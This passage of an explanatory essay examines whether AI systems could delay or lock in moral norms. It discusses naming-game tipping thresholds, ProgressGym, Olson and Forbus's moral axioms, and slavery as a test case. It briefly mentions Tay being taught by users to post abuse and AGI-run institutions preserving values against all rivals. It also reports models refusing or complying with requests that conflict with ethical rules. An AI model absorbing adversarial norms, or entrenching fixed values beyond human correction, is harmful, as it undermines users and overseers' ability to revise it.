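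Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why diversity dropped at the version changes and that something else could have changed at the same time. The measure is also indirect, because someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion reduces the diversity of concepts in the data without necessarily changing any belief. A fall in diversity is only an early sign of the process the researchers describe, since a group can discuss fewer subjects and still change its mind about them.

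### How large a minority has to be

If AI agents increasingly deal with one another, some norms may persist among the agents themselves. Researchers have begun to use the naming game to measure how many dissenting agents it takes to overturn such a norm. In each round, two agents each choose a word without consulting the other, and they score if the words match. After the population has settled on one word, the researchers add agents who always use a different one, and find the smallest share that makes the rest switch.

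Passaro, Flint and colleagues summarise earlier estimates of the threshold in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). Estimates were 25% in an experiment with human groups and between 10% and 40% in theoretical models. In populations of language model agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the threshold also depends heavily on which word is established. In a population of agents based on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. For another pair of words, no number of committed agents could cause the change in one direction, while the opposite change happened without any.

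The dissenters' connections matter too. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which some had many more connections than others. The median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest. If human reform worked similarly, the people with most reason to object would often be in the worst position to succeed. Enslaved people, for example, had far fewer connections to lawmakers than slaveholders did.

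The naming game is a poor model of most moral disputes, though. Its players gain only by agreeing and have no reason to think one word better than another. Abolitionists had reasons that a person could accept while nearly everyone else still disagreed. Only 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage in 1958, far below the human threshold of 25%, yet approval kept rising. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also describes social simulations with language models as still unreliable. Critics of earlier work on the naming game argued that the results might reflect data leakage, meaning the models had already learned about such experiments in training. The researchers disputed this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

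The experiments show that a population of agents can resist change in one direction far more than in the other, even when neither outcome is better. If agents coordinated this way on how to treat tenants or patients, reformers might find some mistaken norms easy to change and others nearly impossible.

### From "value-lock" to value lock-in

Writers on AI have used similar phrases for different dangers. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models. They observed that social movements create new language and challenge dominant accounts of events, while a model trained on older text keeps reproducing earlier, less inclusive accounts. Retraining large models was expensive, so they feared developers would not do it often enough to keep up. They were mainly worried that models would lag behind social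 change, a problem made worse by people's reliance on the output.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) considered a much longer period in *What We Owe the Future*. He used "value lock-in" for an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. He drew on Brown's work to argue that the abolition of slavery had not been inevitable, and concluded that present values could also be seriously wrong and yet survive. Advanced AI could make this possible because software does not age and people can copy it exactly, so a ruler's values would no longer have to die with the ruler.

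In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could preserve a detailed statement of almost any values. They argued that institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values for millions of years or longer. Digital error correction would keep the stored values from drifting, and the institutions could check new AI systems against the originals. They assumed that such an institution would have enough economic and military power to defend itself against every rival.

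The AI in this scenario could have learned its values from typical behaviour, but a dictator, a parliament or a company could also have written them down. Learning from typical behaviour makes the danger worse only in that it would preserve whatever norms were common when the institution took power.

These works describe three outcomes, and the evidence for them is very unequal. One is delay, where a norm changes later than it otherwise would. Simple arithmetic implies a delay wherever people act on a system that is out of date or amplifies the majority view, but nobody appears to have measured one for a real moral norm.

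Loss of diversity means fewer views circulate. The best evidence comes from short writing experiments. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite studies in which people who wrote with a language model produced more similar content, and in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. WildChat adds some weak evidence from ordinary use. Similar essays don't prove that people hold similar moral views, but minority opinions are harder to spread if fewer people write them down.

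The evidence for permanent lock-in is entirely theoretical. Qiu and colleagues proved that it happens under the assumptions of their model, and Finnveden and colleagues argued that it would be technically feasible, but no experiment has shown a human society losing the ability to revise a moral norm because of AI. We could hardly expect to observe such a loss before it happened, so the lack of empirical evidence is only mildly reassuring.

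### Four ways the feedback could fail

Users can ignore the system. If only some people follow its verdicts, the pull shrinks in proportion. With a = 0.05 and d = 0.02 in the small model, the old norm loses its majority if fewer than 40% of users follow them. Reformers are also likely to ignore the system, since they already reject the majority's view. But someone applying for a loan or a place in public housing can't ignore the verdict of the system that decides the application. This reply is therefore much stronger for chatbots than for systems that courts, employers and governments use.

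Rival systems could give different answers. In the same model, the old norm loses its majority once more than 30% of the pull comes from systems that favour the new norm. But the rivals have to differ on that norm, and ten companies that train on the same text and hire similar raters may all supply the same opinion. Systems from countries with different norms would provide more variety, as long as people are free to use them.

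Frequent retraining reduces lag, which answers much of the worry about value-lock. But the system in the small model retrains in every period and still freezes the norm when a is greater than d, because amplifying today's majority is enough. Retraining helps with this only if developers also change how the system turns opinions into answers, or give it some way to look ahead of the majority. As long as developers can still retrain the system, they can correct it, so the lock-in need not be permanent.

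Finally, a language model can express minority views. Its training data includes abolitionist pamphlets as well as planters' letters, and a user can ask it for the best case against a common practice. A pamphlet that only a few hundred people once read could reach millions this way. This helps most when people are wrong about what others think. Sauer describes parents who have their daughters' genitals cut because they believe their neighbours expect it, although the neighbours may privately want to stop too. A system that reported what people privately think could help end such a practice, while one that reported only what they do would encourage every family to continue. Where the majority sincerely supports the norm, accurate reporting helps reformers less, since it only confirms that they are outnumbered.

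## Learning the direction of moral change, or adding principles

Frequent retraining keeps a system close to its society's norms but gives it no grounds for rejecting them. Researchers have tried to provide such grounds by having systems forecast how norms will change, adding principles that data cannot overturn, and training models on moral reasoning as well as verdicts.

### Forecasting from nine centuries of text

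Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, proposed "progress alignment", which means training AI systems to reproduce how moral beliefs improve over time instead of copying the beliefs of one moment. They were responding to the worry about feedback that Qiu and others later studied in the lock-in hypothesis. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022, almost all in English, from online libraries and a large set of legal documents. From this they made 18 models, one small and one large for each century from the 13th to the 21st.

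Each of these models began as Llama 3, a general language model that Meta released in 2024 and had already trained on modern text, so none of them is a vintage model. The researchers then trained each one further on documents from a single century. They had used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean up those documents and translate old English into modern English. When someone asked the large 13th-century model how God and the King were related, it described what people in "many monarchies" often believe, which reads more like a present-day encyclopedia than like something a medieval person would say.

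In the tests, the models stand in for the people of their century. The researchers put 5,104 moral questions to a model and condensed its answers into 19 numbers, which cover such things as its willingness to deceive, its loyalty to a group and its general worldview. They compared two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 if their lists of numbers have the same proportions and falls as the lists diverge. There are three tasks:

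- **PG-Follow** presents the preferences of each century in turn and scores how closely a system matches the current one. Full marks are 8.
- **PG-Predict** presents the same preferences but gives more credit for resembling later centuries. Full marks are 45.
- **PG-Coevolve** adds the system's influence on people. At each step, the researchers train the human stand-in on answers from the next century's model and then on the AI system's answers. They score how closely the stand-in resembles later centuries, again out of 45.

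The simplest method retrains the system on the current century's preferences, while the other methods extrapolate. For each question, the stand-in prefers one of two answers, and the researchers code that preference as +1 or −1. They forecast the next century's value by extending a straight line through the values for the last two. If the preference moved from −1 to +1, the forecast is +3, and the system trains on three copies of that example.

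A more elaborate method fits a curve through the last three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead. Qiu and colleagues give the forecast as 3a − 8b + 6c, where a, b and c are the preferences from oldest to newest. This can go badly wrong once a reform has settled, because a curve fitted to a change that has levelled off then bends back the other way. Suppose the stand-ins defended slavery in one century (−1) and condemned it in the next two (+1 and +1). The forecast is −3 − 8 + 6 = −5, so the system would train on five copies of the defence of slavery.

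The researchers combined each method with two kinds of training on ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model of the raters' preferences, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use one. For PG-Follow and PG-Predict, the table gives the better of two variants, one that builds on the previous century's system and one that starts afresh each century.

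| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current century only | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | Failed | 39.0 |

A system that made no forecasts scored highest on the prediction task. Extrapolation helped under RLHF, but Qiu and colleagues attribute at least part of the curve method's advantage to stability, because repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions. On PG-Coevolve, the curve method scored 39.0 and the best system without forecasts scored 38.6, a difference too small to show much. The researchers call all these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

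They also acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical values only to a limited extent. The models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to questions about basic moral foundations, so a system that never changed would have done fairly well on that part of the test. The steps are also coarse. Nearly the whole shift in American opinion on interracial marriage took about 60 years, which is less than one step.

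No one seems to have published a rerun of these tests with stronger models. Later work has approached the problem with mathematics instead. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people who each have a personal assistant that learns their values and pulls them back towards what it has learned. Leaving out social influence and random variation, a person's values V and the assistant's record of them M change at the rates

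dV/dt = w(E − V) + α(M − V) and dM/dt = λ(V − M),

where E is the set of values that best fits current conditions, w is how fast the person adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its record. If E moves at a steady speed, the person ends up trailing it by (1 + α/λ)/w. With invented rates of w = 0.1 a year, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the assistant lengthens the lag from 10 years to 30. If institutions also adjust to what people value, the delay slows the change in conditions as well.

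Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever its user's values are far from E. In their simulation of a sudden change, this let the user adapt, whereas a fixed pull kept the user's values out of date. But the assistant can follow this rule only if it can tell what E is. E also measures how well values fit their surroundings, and the researchers explicitly make no ethical claim for it. The values that fitted white society in Virginia after 1832 were increasingly proslavery, so the adaptive assistant would have helped a Virginian with doubts about slavery to accept it.

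### Whether a trend can justify a norm

ProgressGym has a similar gap. Its scoring doesn't depend on any assumption about which moral changes are good, so resemblance to later centuries counts as progress. By that standard, a system in 1870 that predicted the segregation laws of the 1880s and 1890s would have earned credit for moral foresight.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that values have become more liberal throughout human history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. If he is right, a machine that extrapolated this trend would be following evidence of moral truth, not just changes in opinion.

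*Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue, points out that from about 1450 Western countries went from hardly any colonising to a great deal of it. One character asks whether Huemer, had he lived in 1750, would have concluded that colonialism was an objective moral truth. Huemer could answer that colonialism served the colonisers' interests and that the liberal trend is broader, so the example doesn't refute him. But this answer judges the trend by something other than its direction, which a machine that only extrapolates can't do.

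Whether moral attitudes have a consistent direction is partly an empirical question. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel outlines a way to test it in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025). He imagines 26 values, such as racial equality or sexual purity, on which a culture can score anywhere from −1 to +1. If values change at random, cultures should move away from any score as easily as they reach it, and trends in one culture should not match those in others. If history bends towards justice, and the correct score for some value is +0.8, cultures near that score should tend to stay there. Cultures that start at −0.6 should move towards it over the centuries, with some setbacks.

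Schwitzgebel proposes surveying the moral values of many cultures over several centuries or even millennia. He has no data yet and says the survey would be hard to do well. Cultures influence and conquer each other, which complicates the survey. If twenty colonies adopted the attitudes of one empire, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than twenty independent changes.

A positive result would not settle the moral question either. Schwitzgebel added the philosopher François Kammerer's point that capitalism might push values in a consistent direction without improving them. A reader suggested in a comment that values might wander at random but with momentum, so that a change tends to continue once it starts. A system could forecast such changes well even if none of them were moral progress.

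People's forecasts of moral change are a poor check on a machine's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable* describes a Vox feature in which 15 experts named present practices they expected people to find unthinkable in 50 years. All but one assumed that history would move towards the views they already advocated. It would be safer to use a forecasting system to identify practices that are losing support and leave people to examine the reasons, so that the trend doesn't determine whether a practice is judged wrong.

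### Principles that training cannot overturn

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and withdrew it the same day after users had taught it to post abuse. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, uses Tay to argue that a system that learns norms only from data depends on luck. The same process gives it sound moral views or the opposite, depending on the views of the people around it. Even when such a system is right that cruelty is wrong, it is right only because its designers happened to put it among people who think so.

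Olson wants to keep some learning from data, because many norms, such as what to wear to a business meeting, are conventions that no principle determines and that a newcomer can learn only from other people. For moral norms, however, Olson wants the system to trace each verdict to a basic principle, such as the wrongness of harming others, and to reject anything people tell it that conflicts with that principle.

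In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) added five moral axioms to their norm-learning program, which adopts a verdict once the estimated support for it reaches 0.9. Evidence cannot change the axioms. Four prohibit harming an agent, restricting freedom, being unfair and blocking access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others.

The program applies an axiom by finding a chain of facts that leads to it. To judge whether kicking a dog is acceptable, it looks up the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. The axiom is that harming an agent is impermissible, so the program concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible too, however many people have told it otherwise.

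Olson and Forbus took descriptions of bad behaviour from psychological studies of how people distinguish morality from convention. They reversed the verdicts, so that the training data presented hitting people and eating with one's fingers as obligatory. After training, they tested the program with and without the axioms. To answer correctly, it had to reject the reversed verdicts on moral items but adopt them on conventions.

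| Items | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral duties | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms protected the prohibitions without stopping the program from learning local manners. The only convention it rejected was talking back to a teacher, which it had connected with harm. The difference between prohibitions and duties is logical. A ban on all harm implies a ban on every particular kind of harm, but a general duty to help doesn't imply a duty to share a particular meal with a particular person, so the program could not derive a reason to reject the claim that sharing is wrong.

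The score of 27 out of 27 is less impressive than it looks. The version without axioms was trained only on reversed verdicts, so it could hardly have scored above zero on the moral items. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that matched their axioms. They also added concepts by hand when the program's database lacked one that an axiom needed. The experiment is still useful because it shows that fixed principles can withstand bad training when the program has the right background facts.

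Whether the axiom against restricting freedom condemns slavery depends on how the database classifies enslaved people. A slaveholding programmer could have kept the axiom but entered them as property, and the program would then not have applied the axiom to them. Similarly, the program judges kicking a dog to be wrong because its database counts dogs as agents. A database that classified dogs differently would have produced a different verdict from the same principle.

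People who write principles are influenced by their period as much as people who supply data are. Olson concedes that one could describe the method as merely placing the programmers' authority above everyone else's, but replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. That is plausible, since people in most centuries could have agreed that unprovoked harm is wrong. But abstract principles require more judgment to apply, and the prejudices of the period can return at that stage. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's earlier requirement that designers state and justify their principles at least lets other people challenge those principles.

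Fixed principles could also reduce variety. When Tomašev and colleagues added values written by a developer to their model, different communities moved towards the same position because of those values, even when the communities had little contact. This spreads a correct view quickly if the developer's principles are right, but it also spreads any mistake in them to every community. Because the principles are shielded from bad data by being fixed, good data can't correct the mistake either.

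### Learning from arguments

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a written protest against slavery to their local Quaker meeting. They started from a rule that every Quaker slaveholder already accepted, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. They said that the rule made no exception for descent or colour. They reminded their readers that European travellers at sea feared that Turkish ships would capture them and sell them as slaves. Since those travellers would think it wrong for anyone to enslave them, the rule forbade them to enslave Africans. The settlers also argued that buying a stolen person was no better than stealing one.

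The argument showed that a common practice conflicted with a general rule and a feeling its readers already had, so it needed no moral principle from a later century. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it on, and the yearly meeting declined to give a judgment. In 1688, a system that counted opinions would have recorded four people against slavery, while one that could assess their reasoning might have agreed with them, 88 years before Pennsylvania's Quakers required members to free their slaves.

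Qiu and colleagues also think reasoning could overcome one limit of extrapolation. A trend can strengthen or weaken a moral idea that people already have, but it can't produce a new one, and they think new concepts have been a main force in moral progress. They suggest using AI systems to help with moral philosophy.

*MoralReason* (2025) comes closer to this than most alignment work. It criticises earlier methods for training models to give the right output regardless of how they reach it, and it describes training agents to deliberate in the styles of different ethical traditions. A model trained this way can show its reasons, so a person can check them. But someone has to choose the traditions, and each tradition has had followers who defended slavery.

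Another approach is to look for judgments that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to draw moral judgments out of a model without human labels, and its test statements include one that people should not be held in slavery or servitude. Searching for consistency could expose the conflict that the Germantown settlers noticed. But a model could also resolve that conflict by concluding, as proslavery writers did, that the rule about treating others well never covered Africans, and that position could be consistent too.

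A model that reasons about common practices also has to be willing to question them. In a small informal test, one experimenter told five models the story of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed in 1689 for denying that God exists, then asked for present-day taboos that might also deserve questioning. The prompt excluded views that any large group holds openly and asked about things people may not discuss, rather than things they may not do. Three of the models were Anthropic's Claude models, two were OpenAI's, and each received the prompt ten times.

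The models often named taboos that the experimenter considered genuine, even though their developers had trained them to avoid giving offence. GPT-4o did worst. An earlier version of the prompt produced some odd answers, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5's answer that it is taboo to say a person can have a deeper relationship with another person than with a dog.

Ten runs per model are too few to rank the models reliably, and the scoring was subjective. One of the experimenter's rules of thumb was to count a taboo as genuine if breaking it on Twitter would have felt uncomfortable. The models may also have repeated taboos from published lists, and one reader replied that every example in the post was already familiar from public debates. Most importantly, the test did not score whether a model could tell mistaken taboos from the many that protect people.

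The models in that test are now well out of date, and no one seems to have repeated it with current ones. A later, related benchmark, Philosophy Bench, tested how models act when a request conflicts with an ethical principle. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty-based rule, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ethical stance more than the other models did when instructed to favour either duties or consequences.

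That flexibility is a serious weakness in a system meant to learn from arguments. A slaveholder could instruct such a model to reason from property rights and receive a fluent defence of slavery. Even without instructions, a model has to learn what makes an argument good, and it learns this partly from text and raters. If most raters in a slaveholding society found proslavery arguments convincing, a model trained on their ratings would learn to treat those arguments as good reasoning, and would again reproduce the majority's opinion. People can inspect arguments more easily than counts, but they may share the model's prejudices.

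### Slavery in 1780

No one has built any of these systems with data from 1780, so claims about the verdicts they would have produced on slavery that year rest on reasoning rather than experiment.

A forecasting system's predictions about slavery in 1780 would have depended on the region and period its data covered. Over the previous two centuries, the Atlantic slave trade had grown enormously and the colonies had written slavery into law, so a forecast based on that whole period would have predicted more slavery. A forecast based on the last few years in Pennsylvania would have predicted less, since the Quakers had turned against slaveholding and the legislature passed a gradual abolition law in 1780. In Virginia, a forecast based on the debates of the 1780s would have looked right for some years and then failed when opinion there hardened in favour of slavery. The system's designers could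 not have known in 1780 which period to extrapolate from, because that required knowing what happened later.

The result of adding principles would have depended on a few words in them. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 stated that all men are by nature equally free, but its drafters added the phrase "enter into a state of society" to exclude the enslaved. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 declared all men free and equal without that phrase, and in 1783 the state's chief justice told a jury that slavery was incompatible with the constitution. In 1806 Virginia's highest court refused to apply the state's declaration to people of African descent. A system given the Massachusetts principle might therefore have condemned slavery three years before the court did, while one given Virginia's could have approved of it.

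A system that learned from arguments would have had good arguments against slavery to learn from. The Germantown protest was lost by then and resurfaced only in 1844, but John Woolman had published a similar argument from the same rule in 1754, and other critics had followed. The system's sources would also have included defences of slavery based on scripture, property and the supposed inferiority of Africans. If it had tested whether a slaveholder would accept the same treatment, it could have condemned slavery even in Virginia, where recent opinion and the written principles were less helpful. But it would probably have approved of slavery if it had judged arguments by how many educated Virginians they had persuaded.
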